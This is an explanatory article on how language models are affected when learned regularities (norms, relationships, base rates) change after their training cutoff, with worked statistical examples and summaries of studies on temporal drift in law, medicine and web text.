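# How language models should reason about regularities that may have stopped holding since training

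## What does it mean for a learned regularity to go stale?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights so that the predictions fit the text better. They mostly don't enter facts or rules one by one. The model learns patterns about mortgages, table manners or the symptoms of flu because they recur in the text and help with prediction.

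After training, the developers fix the weights and release the model. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model, whose data mostly ended in September 2021, "does not learn from its experience". Most models in service in 2026 still work this way. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that developers seldom update a deployed model because each change to the weights needs training infrastructure, can damage existing abilities, and requires new evaluation and safety checks.

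A model is already somewhat out of date when it is released, and it becomes more so the longer it stays in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a training cutoff of January 2026, a release date of June 9, 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than June 9, 2027, so the model's last answer will come at least sixteen months after its last training text. Some gaps are much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists a cutoff of October 1, 2023, and OpenAI plans to keep versions of that model running until January 14, 2027, more than three years later. Claude Opus 3 learned from data up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page dates its retirement to January 2026, but Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers after that.

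A single cutoff date is also only approximate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page states a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes web pages that OpenAI's crawler collected from about March 2013 to May 2026, and gives August 6, 2026 as the latest date of data collection. A model's sense of the present therefore draws on more than a decade of text, and its effective cutoff, the date up to which it knows a given subject, is often earlier than the stated one.

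Developers can work around fixed weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that let a system keep learning after release. Many of them store new material outside the weights, in memories, skill libraries and rules of interaction. Tablan and colleagues tested one such method on simulated bank customers. After each failed task, the system received the correct solution and wrote itself a short rule for next time, and Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. Such rules cover only situations where someone has supplied feedback. Methods that change the weights during use are less developed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses an experiment in which a model did this, but its task was to repair a broken version of the model, not to detect changes in the world.

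### Facts and regularities

Sometimes a single fact goes out of date, as when a model names a prime minister who has since left office. The error is confined to one sentence, anyone can check it against one source, and correcting it leaves the model's other answers mostly unchanged. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with errors of this sort. Of the six models in the study, Llama-2 had the earliest cutoff (September 2022) and the most cases of stale recall, 190 in 3,511 samples.

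A regularity is a general pattern that a model has learned. It can be a relationship between things, a norm or rule, or a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of cases. A chatbot needs all three to answer sensibly when someone asks whether a bank is likely to give them a mortgage on their salary.

- The relationship is between income and risk: people who earn more tend to be safer borrowers.
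- The norm is the bank's lending policy, for instance how large a loan it allows on a given salary.
- The base rate is the share of borrowers who fail to repay.

Any of these regularities can go stale, meaning it held in the period the training text describes but no longer holds, or holds with a different strength. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes two ways this can happen. An old method of judging creditworthiness from income may slowly fail as wages rise across an economy, and a lender may change its loan policy overnight. A recession can shift the third regularity by raising the share of borrowers who default.

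Suppose the chatbot replies, "You should have no trouble." This reply relies on assumptions about lending policy, income as a guide to risk, and the default rate. Because it leaves them unstated, neither the reader nor a fact-checker has anything to dispute.

A search can easily find who is prime minister now, but it may find nothing usable on how strongly income now predicts loan default, because somebody would have to work that out from recent data. Written rules, such as a bank's policy or a medical guideline, are a partial exception because they can be looked up, but somebody still has to suspect a change before searching for it.

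An outdated relationship can also affect many more answers than an outdated name, which matters only in answers that mention it. The same belief about income and risk can enter advice on renting or buying, a reply to a landlord's question about a tenant, a school essay on inequality and software that scores loan applicants. It can bias each of these slightly, often in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out.

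### Three ways the pattern can shift

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed terms for this problem while studying much simpler systems than language models, such as programs that classify loan applications as good or bad risks. Here x stands for what one can observe about a case, such as income and deposit, and y for what one wants to know, such as whether the borrower defaults. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination of x and y occurs. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines drift as a change in this distribution between time t and time t + 1.

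One can split the joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows a scheme from 2012 that sorts changes by which piece moves.

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of cases changes. P(x) moves while P(y given x) stays put. More high earners apply for loans, but an applicant on any particular income is exactly as risky as before.
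- *Prior probability shift*: the outcome becomes more or less common. P(y) moves while P(x given y) stays put. More borrowers default, but defaulters have the same range of incomes as earlier defaulters did.
- *Concept shift*: the same case now leads to a different outcome. P(y given x) moves. Two applicants with identical finances, five years apart, carry different risks.

The names vary a good deal between authors. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), for example, also calls the first type "virtual" drift and a change in P(y given x) "real" drift. The types also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) constructs a case that belongs to both of the first two types, in which P(y) changes, P(x) changes as a result, and P(y given x) stays the same. This can happen when x separates the two outcomes perfectly.

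Real examples are often hard to classify. The credit-scoring paper treats rising wages as covariate shift, because the distribution of incomes has changed. But if prices rose too, a salary of 40,000 buys less than it did, and a borrower earning it may well be a worse risk than before, which would be concept shift. The difference matters because pure covariate shift is the mildest of the three for a model that has learned its subject well. A rule that is right at every income stays right when more high earners apply. Covariate shift causes problems when the training data held few such cases, or when someone asks about the average applicant.

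The scheme fits language models only loosely. If x is the question and its context and y is the right answer, relationships and norms belong mainly to P(y given x) and base rates to P(y). But a language model has no fixed list of inputs, and nobody can read its P(y given x) off the weights. The split still helps identify what needs repair, as the next example shows.

### A test that has not changed

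A medical test catches 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy people (its specificity). At first, the prevalence (the base rate of the disease among people who take the test) is 10%. Later the disease becomes rarer and the prevalence falls to 1%.

| Out of 10,000 people tested | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
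| Have it and test positive | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy but test positive | 450 | 495 |
| All positive results | 1,350 | 585 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 67% | 15% |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem. With sensitivity a, specificity b and prevalence ϕ, *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* gives the chance that a positive result is right as

aϕ / (aϕ + (1 − b)(1 − ϕ))

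which comes to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 0.67 in the first period and 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.15 in the second. Better tests do not escape the effect. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* takes a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity and a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Among 100,000 people that makes 99 true positives and 999 false ones, so a positive result is right about 9% of the time.

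This is prior probability shift, because P(y) fell while P(x given y), the behavior of the test, stayed the same. The fall in P(y) also changed P(y given x) a lot, so what was learned about P(y given x) went stale along with the base rate. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* points out this side effect in general terms.

A language model whose training text all dates from the first period would learn that a positive result usually means disease, because in the case notes, articles and forum posts it was trained on, positive results usually turned out to be real. Its facts about the test would still be correct later, since the test still catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, but a positive result would no longer usually mean disease.

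Many human readers would miss this too. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes a common mistake about a prostate cancer test. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive (the test's sensitivity), and people conclude that a positive result almost certainly means cancer. Anyone who reads sensitivity this way will see no change between the two periods, because the sensitivity has not changed.

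A negative result is right 98.8% of the time in the first period and 99.9% in the second, so the outdated model very slightly underestimates the reliability of negative results, while it greatly overestimates that of positive ones. A general instruction to be more doubtful would correct the error about positive results but worsen the one about negative results.

Someone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct the old answer. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes using Bayes' theorem to adjust old predictions to new class proportions. The old answer of 67% is equivalent to odds of 2:1. The odds of disease before any test have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of eleven. Dividing 2:1 by eleven gives 2:11, or about 15%. This correction assumes that the test still behaves as it did, which is itself a regularity, though probably a more stable one. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical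 Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but adds that population factors can make them vary with prevalence.

### Sudden and gradual change

Sudden drift happens at a definite moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the abrupt change in consumer behavior when COVID-19 arrived and the effect of new market regulations as examples. A fairly sudden shift from one stable pattern to another is usually called a regime change.

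Slower change can be gradual or incremental. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist and the new one becomes more common, as when some banks adopt a new lending rule while others keep the old one. In incremental drift, a single pattern slowly changes in strength, as when income becomes a slightly worse guide to risk each year. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first few cases of a gradual change are easy to mistake for random noise, and that incremental change is noticeable only over a long period. Old patterns can also return, as seasonal ones do, so discarding them is not always right.

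Whether a change counts as sudden or gradual depends on the period over which it is measured. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls drift gradual if the pattern never moves by more than a chosen amount within a chosen period. A norm that takes eighteen months to change looks gradual to someone living through it, but the change is effectively sudden for a model whose training cutoff came before it began and whose user is writing after it ended.

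Much of this research concerns systems that receive a steady stream of new cases and can detect when their error rate rises. A language model with fixed weights has no such stream unless someone supplies one. If a regularity breaks suddenly after the cutoff, the training text may contain no sign of the break, and the model's error goes from zero to its full size at once. Before the break, the relevant quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a regularity which still holds will break. A slow change may have begun before the cutoff, in which case the training text contains both the older pattern and the beginnings of the newer one, and the error grows as the model ages.

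### Calibration

A model that cannot tell whether a pattern still holds can at least express a suitable amount of doubt. The standard for this is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% probability turn out to be true. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. In the first period of the medical example, a model that ignored the test and gave everyone a 10% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify who has the disease.

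The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that the model was highly calibrated after the first stage of training. Such a finding holds for the questions the developers used and the period those questions came from. Suppose a model gives a 67% chance of disease to everyone who tests positive. When prevalence is 10%, the model is calibrated, because 900 of every 1,350 people who test positive have the disease. If prevalence falls to 1%, the model still gives 67%, but only 15% of people who test positive have the disease. The model's weights haven't changed. If the developers rerun their original test questions, the model will still appear calibrated, because those questions and answers date from when prevalence was 10%.

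## How much worse do language models get as the world moves past their training data?

Temporal generalization is how well a model trained on text from one period performs on text from a later one. To measure it, researchers train a model on text from before some date, test it on text written afterwards, and compare it with a similar model whose training text includes the later period. They need the second model because the later text may be harder to predict even for an up-to-date model.

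Many of these tests report perplexity. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 22 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

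### The first measurements

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models with 287 million weights on news articles and on abstracts of scientific papers. One model in each pair learned only from documents up to September 2017, while the other learned from the same amount of text but with documents from 2018 and 2019 included. They then measured how well each model predicted new documents from 2018 and 2019. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection (22.45 against 21.11), 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on a second, much larger news collection. The gap widened over the two years.

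The 16% figure partly reflects how much text from the test years was used to train the up-to-date model in the comparison. Such text made up 35% of that model's training data in the larger news collection, compared with 6% in the smaller one.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a bigger model, with 448 million weights. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall, but it got worse at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller up-to-date model had lower perplexity. Making the model 60% larger therefore did not solve the problem, though both models are tiny by the standards of 2026. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarizes later experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer, more capable models often declined faster on tasks about the future. But a more capable model starts from a higher level, so its answers aren't necessarily worse even if it declines faster.

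Perplexity only indirectly reflects what a user would notice. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured performance on eight tasks, including summarizing news and guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labeled examples of each task from one period at a time, then tested it on other periods. They scored most tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. Over five years, the drop in score ranged from 1 point on the restaurant reviews to 40 points on guessing a US politician's party from a single tweet.

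Results on the party task for the earliest and latest years (F1):

| Training | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled tweets from 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| The same, plus unlabeled text from 2020 | 90.9 | 50.8 |
| Labeled tweets from 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

A score of 48 is about what you would get by flipping a coin. Training on more text from 2020 barely helped, but training on tweets labeled with the correct party helped a great deal.

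The base rate changed, with Republican tweets outnumbering Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the ratio reversed by 2020. The link between text and label probably changed too, since a politician attacking the president was likely to be a Republican in 2015 and a Democrat in 2020. This is a guess, because Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in that link. But it fits the bottom row of the table, where a model trained on 2020 tweets did no better than chance on older ones. If unfamiliar vocabulary were the main problem, that model should have done reasonably well.

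### One model for each year

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured decay on web text over more than a decade. They used three collections that developers train language models on: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their makers filtered it differently. They trained a separate model from scratch on each year of each collection, then tested it on the other years. Each model had 411 million weights and was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

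Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.00 on text from 2015 and 3.20 on text from 2020, while a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.15 on the same 2020 text. Most of the older model's 0.20 rise comes from the 2020 text being harder to predict. Its excess loss, the gap between the two models on that text, is only 0.05. Lazaridou and colleagues found a 16% rise in perplexity, which is equivalent to a loss difference of about 0.15, although their comparison model was also trained on text from other years.

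Excess loss therefore shows how much better a newer model would do, but not whether the old model has become worse. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, insist on separating these questions, because a model can perform as well as it always did for years while a newer one surpasses it.

In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were close together and grew smoothly as they moved apart. It was also larger when a model predicted later text, which is what users always need, than when it predicted earlier text. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) found a stronger version of this asymmetry in programs that moderate online comments. Their F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by up to 0.31 on later comments and hardly at all on earlier ones. A possible reason for the asymmetry is that news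 builds on older stories, so vocabulary accumulates. For web text, there is also a simpler reason. Pages are dated by when they were crawled, and a page that Common Crawl fetched in 2020 may have been online for a long time. A model trained on the 2020 crawl has therefore probably learned from a lot of older writing, while a model trained on the 2013 crawl has learned nothing from later years.

The smooth growth is an average, and the number of years between two periods only roughly indicates how much the data changed. *Time Matters* (2024) found that performance on biomedical tasks fell most between the periods whose data differed most, which were not always the periods furthest apart.

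Part of the drift also comes from the way Common Crawl gathers pages. In 2017 it began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct hosts (roughly, websites) doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. If a model is trained on 2016 text and tested on 2018 text, the test therefore includes kinds of websites that existed in 2016 but were missing from the archive. Thomas and colleagues checked two other explanations. The collections' quality scores stayed mostly flat, so changes in filtering don't seem to account for the drift. Text that looks AI-generated became much more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the drift had begun years earlier.

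All three collections show an effect in the same direction, but the 2017 expansion makes its exact size hard to trust.

### Old scores as a guide to new ones

Developers and buyers usually judge a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. That score is itself a learned regularity ("this model gets about 80% of these right"), and it can stop holding. In the second half of their study, Thomas and colleagues tested 19 openly available models on 12 sets of tasks with dates attached, such as classifying patents, matching court opinions to precedents and rating software vulnerabilities. The 19 were 13 models from four families and, for six of those models, a variant that reasons at length before answering.

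They then tried to predict each model's score in a given year from a single earlier score, between one and eight years old. Older scores gave larger errors. Predicting the next year's score by averaging all past years, which is close to what a single benchmark figure does, was off by 3.1 percentage points on average. Reusing the previous year's score was off by 2.0 points. Chronos-2, a model built for forecasting series of numbers, did only slightly better, at 1.9, and extending a straight line through past scores was off by 2.8.

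A few points in score can change which model looks best. In sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the highest average past score in each of the 11 years that Thomas and colleagues examined, but a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B performed best in 10 of those years.

Language models don't always score worse on later material. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, without web access. Both did worse on later material in SCIDOCA, where the model reads a paragraph with its citations removed and works out which papers it cited. But they did better on later material in StreamingQA, which asks short questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020.

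Neither trend clearly shows that the models' knowledge has gone out of date. The StreamingQA articles all appeared years before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so the improvement shows only that the model answers questions about some past years better than others. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses among the papers the source paper cites, so the task gets harder if reference lists get longer. Several of the other datasets also end before the models' training cutoffs.

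Thomas and colleagues ran a stricter check on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by month. They used only months after each model's cutoff, both for the scores they predicted and for the earlier scores they predicted from. Predictions based on the latest score still had 39% less error than those based on the historical average. However, *Test of Time* (2025) found that drops in performance after a cutoff can vanish when a language model rewords the questions.

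### Calculating a future model from past ones

If a model's weights change in a regular way from one month's training to the next, extending the trend might produce next month's model early. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested this idea and several more cautious ones in *Temporal Generalization*. They trained a model on successive periods of data, saving the weights after each. Using only the saved weights, they tried to build a model that would do better on future data than the latest one. The tasks included predicting and summarizing news, sorting headlines and papers by topic, and classifying satellite images.

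Interpolation stays among the weights already saved, for instance by averaging them. Extrapolation goes beyond them. With one saved model per month, the simplest version is

new weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights)

Setting α to 1 repeats last month's change, and setting it to 0 keeps the latest model. A negative value moves back toward the older model.

No method reliably beat the latest model. Averaging usually did worse, probably because the older weights reflected conditions that had passed, and extrapolation also did worse. For the news summaries, Madaan and colleagues also chose α with hindsight, using future data that a real developer wouldn't have. The best value changed over time. It was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means moving the weights backwards.

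Shrinking all the latest weights by a common factor was a partial exception, lowering perplexity on both news tasks but doing poorly on several others. Madaan and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overconfidence. If that is right, the shrunken model assigned less probability to things staying the same, without getting better at predicting what would change.

Extrapolating a model's weights is difficult partly because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behavior. Swapping two internal units along with their connections, for example, doesn't change the output. A trend in the weights therefore need not correspond to a trend in the world. Madaan and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true rule changed smoothly. Extrapolation worked for a simple linear model, which has only one set of weights for each rule, but failed for a small neural network.

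A better method might get around that obstacle, but a deeper one would remain, because past data alone cannot determine what happens next. Suppose the share of borrowers who default was 2%, then 3%, then 4%. Next year it could be 5% because the trend continues, 4% because it has leveled off, or 2% because a recession has ended. All three futures are compatible with the same past numbers. Any procedure that uses only those numbers must give the same answer in every case, so it will be wrong in most. To prefer one answer, the forecaster has to assume something about how default rates change, and the past numbers cannot guarantee that the assumption will keep holding. Madaan and colleagues connect this to the No Free Lunch theorem, the result that no learning method is best across all possible problems.

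Anyone who uses the latest model, or the latest score, is also assuming that the near future will resemble the recent past. That was largely true of the data in both studies, so the approach did well, but it would do badly just after a regime change.

### What a rise in loss is made of

These averages combine at least three effects: new words appear, people write about different topics, and relationships the model learned stop holding. A model can have high excess loss because of new names even when the regularities it learned still hold.

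New names and words account for a noticeable part of the rise. Lazaridou and colleagues found that predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest, and that predictions worsened faster for politics and sports than for lifestyle topics. They also identified 287 words that were new or suddenly common in 2018 and 2019, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 overall. It was 695 when a word first appeared in a document but 76 the second time, if the first appearance was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. An outdated premise is harder to correct this way, since people rarely write their premises down.

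Broken relationships, by contrast, can almost disappear in an average. In the medical example, the chance that a positive result was right fell from 67% to 15% as the disease became rarer. Suppose a text reports a positive result and the next word reveals whether the patient has the disease. For a model that still assigns 67%, the excess loss at that word is

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.67) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.33) ≈ 0.58

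If one word in a thousand were of this kind, the average loss would rise by about 0.0006, around a hundredth of the gap that Lazaridou and colleagues found on their smaller news collection. But anyone who asked the model about a positive result would get a probability more than four times too high.

*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) isolates the effect of new words. It compares 100 English sentences, each containing a new word, with near-copies that use a common word instead. Commercial translation systems and two GPT models correctly translated 34–47% of the originals into Chinese, and 67–73% of the copies. Some of the difficult words were old ones with new meanings, such as "ice" for a gasoline or diesel car parked in a charging spot, which models tended to take literally.

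*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) measures changes in vocabulary, sentence structure and word meaning separately. Together, the three measures predicted a model's accuracy on unfamiliar text better than earlier measures did. But they describe only the inputs, P(x) in the notation of the previous section. If every review in a collection kept its wording but its rating flipped from good to bad, all three measures would stay the same.

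Agarwal and Nenkova studied tasks where the correct answer does not depend on the date, such as finding names in tweets or restoring capital letters, although the words and topics in the texts could change over time. Models first trained on large amounts of general text did not deteriorate on every task, but retraining them on recent examples always helped. Models without that general training deteriorated sharply. Broad training seems to give some protection against changes in language.

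Newer general training text may give less protection when the link between text and answer changes. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compared models on social media tasks and found no clear advantage for models whose general training text covered the test period. This agrees with the party-guessing result, where newer labels helped far more than newer text. However, both studies used small models fine-tuned for one task, while a modern chatbot learns most of its regularities from general text, so the results are only a rough guide to how chatbots behave.

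Some evidence also suggests that the most useful patterns become outdated first. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of model on yearbook portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts with known dates. The models that relied on narrow, highly informative features were the most accurate on data from their training period, but their accuracy declined fastest outside it. Models built on broader, pretrained representations started out less accurate and declined more gradually. Holzinger and Colletti add that the different types of shift rarely occur alone, so even these results can't show how much of the decline came from changed relationships.

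The choice of test data also limits these results. Madaan and colleagues took four of their datasets from *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark whose designers deliberately chose data on which performance falls gradually over time. Averages over such data probably overstate how quickly performance declines on a typical task, and they provide very little evidence about regularities that break suddenly.

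## Do models keep applying rules, recommendations and attitudes that have changed?

A model can apply an outdated regularity for two reasons. If a rule changed after the training cutoff, the training text contains little or nothing about the new version. If the rule changed before the cutoff, the training text contains both versions, and the model can match a version to the wrong period.

Rules, recommendations and attitudes are regularities rather than single facts, since a rule about tenants applies to every tenancy and a treatment recommendation to every patient with the condition. Researchers have tested models on law, medicine and public attitudes, and most of their results concern changes that came before the training cutoff. Newer training text would teach a model about a change it doesn't know of, but would help less if the model confuses the old and new versions, because it has already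 trained on both.

### Laws amended after the cutoff

In February 2025, a tenant in Germany receives notice to leave and emails the landlord to object that moving would cause hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it is not a signed letter. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, the section has required only "text form", which includes email. A model that knows only the older rule would side with the landlord.

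This question is one of 312 in *Asking For An Old Friend*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 697 candidate questions from successive versions of six German statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer then kept the ones that were legally sound and had different answers under the old and new versions.

Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024. The researchers put these to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end before that date, in four settings. In the first, each model had only its weights. In the second, it could choose to search the web. The other two settings used a date filter, a program that read the date of the events from the question and discarded every version of the law not in force on that date. The model then received the provisions whose text was most similar to the question in one setting, and the provisions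 it chose from the statute's table of contents in the other. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

Share of the 115 questions with a fully correct legal outcome:

| | Model alone | Web search | Date filter, by similarity | Date filter, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |

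The 40% in the first column overstates what ChatGPT-5.1 knew, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, and guessing would get about half of those right. Without outside help, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question.

ChatGPT-5.1 also never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, and these were graded as failures. It got the outcome right on about 30% of the questions it did answer. Both models had been instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to say so if the information was insufficient. They had no texts in this setting, so declining was arguably correct.

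Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 a lot and ChatGPT-5.1 very little. ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law without error in 17% of its answers with search and 14% without. This may be because a model is unlikely to search for an amendment if nothing prompts it to check whether the law has changed. The date filter made that check unnecessary, but even then only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning, so having the right text fixed the conclusions more often than the arguments for them.

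### Medical advice revised before the cutoff

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the existing research on a medical question, and updates many of them as new research appears. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 abstracts of these reviews into MedRevQA, a collection of questions with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them. Those 512 make up a second collection, MedChangeQA, whose verdicts two annotators checked by hand.

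Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for their verdicts and scored the same answers twice, first against the old verdict and then against the new one. The scores below are F1, averaged over the three verdicts.

| | Scored on old verdicts | Scored on new verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |
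| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 |

Six of the eight models match the old verdicts better than the new ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The table supports this only weakly, because the scores in both columns are close to the 33 or so expected from guessing at random among three verdicts. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32–41% of their answers, compared with 33% for random guessing.

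The gaps between the columns are also hard to interpret because the mix of verdicts changed. "Supported" is the right answer to 221 of the questions under the new verdicts but only 152 under the old ones. A model that always answered "supported" would score 20 on the new verdicts and 15 on the old, while one that always answered "not enough information" would score 16 on the new and 21 on the old. A bias toward one verdict could therefore produce gaps as large as most of those in the table.

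In 2014 a Cochrane review concluded that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies and recommended a change in practice. The 2023 update rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and recommended further large trials. Mistral 24B answered that probiotics can reduce the risk, and cited the 2014 review. The models' training cutoffs fall in 2023, so Mistral 24B may never have trained on the update, but the great majority of the new verdicts in MedChangeQA are from before 2023.

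On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Because the drop begins six years before 2023, a training cutoff in that year can't explain it.

A likelier cause is the amount of text about each review. OLMo 2's training data is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appeared in it. The counts fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. Suppose 900 pages in the training data repeat an old recommendation and 100 give its replacement. Most of the 900 were correct when written, and few have been updated to show when the recommendation changed. A model trained to predict this text will usually produce the old recommendation unless something in the question points to the newer one. The counts fit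 this explanation but don't prove it, because newer reviews may also cover harder questions.

The gap between old and new answers is larger in tests based on treatment guidelines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive guidelines from the same medical organizations and created TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question describes a clinical situation and names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

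One question concerns a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and signs of diabetes and liver disease. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline bases the diagnosis on body mass index alone and sets the threshold at 25, so she does not have obesity. Its 2024 guideline also requires a measurement such as waist size, and then a check for related illness regardless of body mass index, so under that guideline she does have obesity.

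GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. The remaining answers were wrong in some other way, unusable, or "I don't know". GPT-4.1 did about as well, while the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the current recommendation 54% of the time and the outdated one 27%. GPT-4o chose the outdated recommendation only 8% of the time because it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions, and it chose the current one only 45% of the time.

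Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest the same cause as before, that established guidelines have collected years of citations while new ones take up much less of the training text. If this is right, a model's knowledge of medical advice starts to decline years before its official cutoff, and a guideline published a year before that date may be nearly as unfamiliar to the model as one published just after it.

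### When the older rule is the right one

On March 3, 2017, German police stopped a driver who smelled of alcohol and slurred his words. An officer ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was on duty and available. This was unlawful, because at the time only a judge could give the order unless waiting would endanger the investigation. The current rule, which lets officers order blood samples themselves for certain traffic offenses, including drunk driving, took effect on August 24, 2017. A model that applies it to this case will wrongly conclude that the officer acted lawfully.

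The error in the driver's case is recency bias, a preference for the newer rule or document even where the older one applies, whereas the error in the tenant's case was keeping the old rule. A standing instruction to use the latest version of the law would help the tenant but mislead anyone reviewing the driver's case. Cases like the driver's aren't rare, because courts, tax advisers and auditors regularly deal with past events.

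*Asking For An Old Friend* contains 197 questions of this second type. Of these, 113 depend on one provision and 84 on several, of which at least one has since changed. The researchers used newer models here, since the relevant law was years old and the difficulty lay in recognizing that it applied. The shares of fully correct outcomes were:

| | Model alone | Web search | Date filter, by similarity | Date filter, by table of contents |
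|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2, one provision | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, several | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one provision | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, one provision | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, several | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

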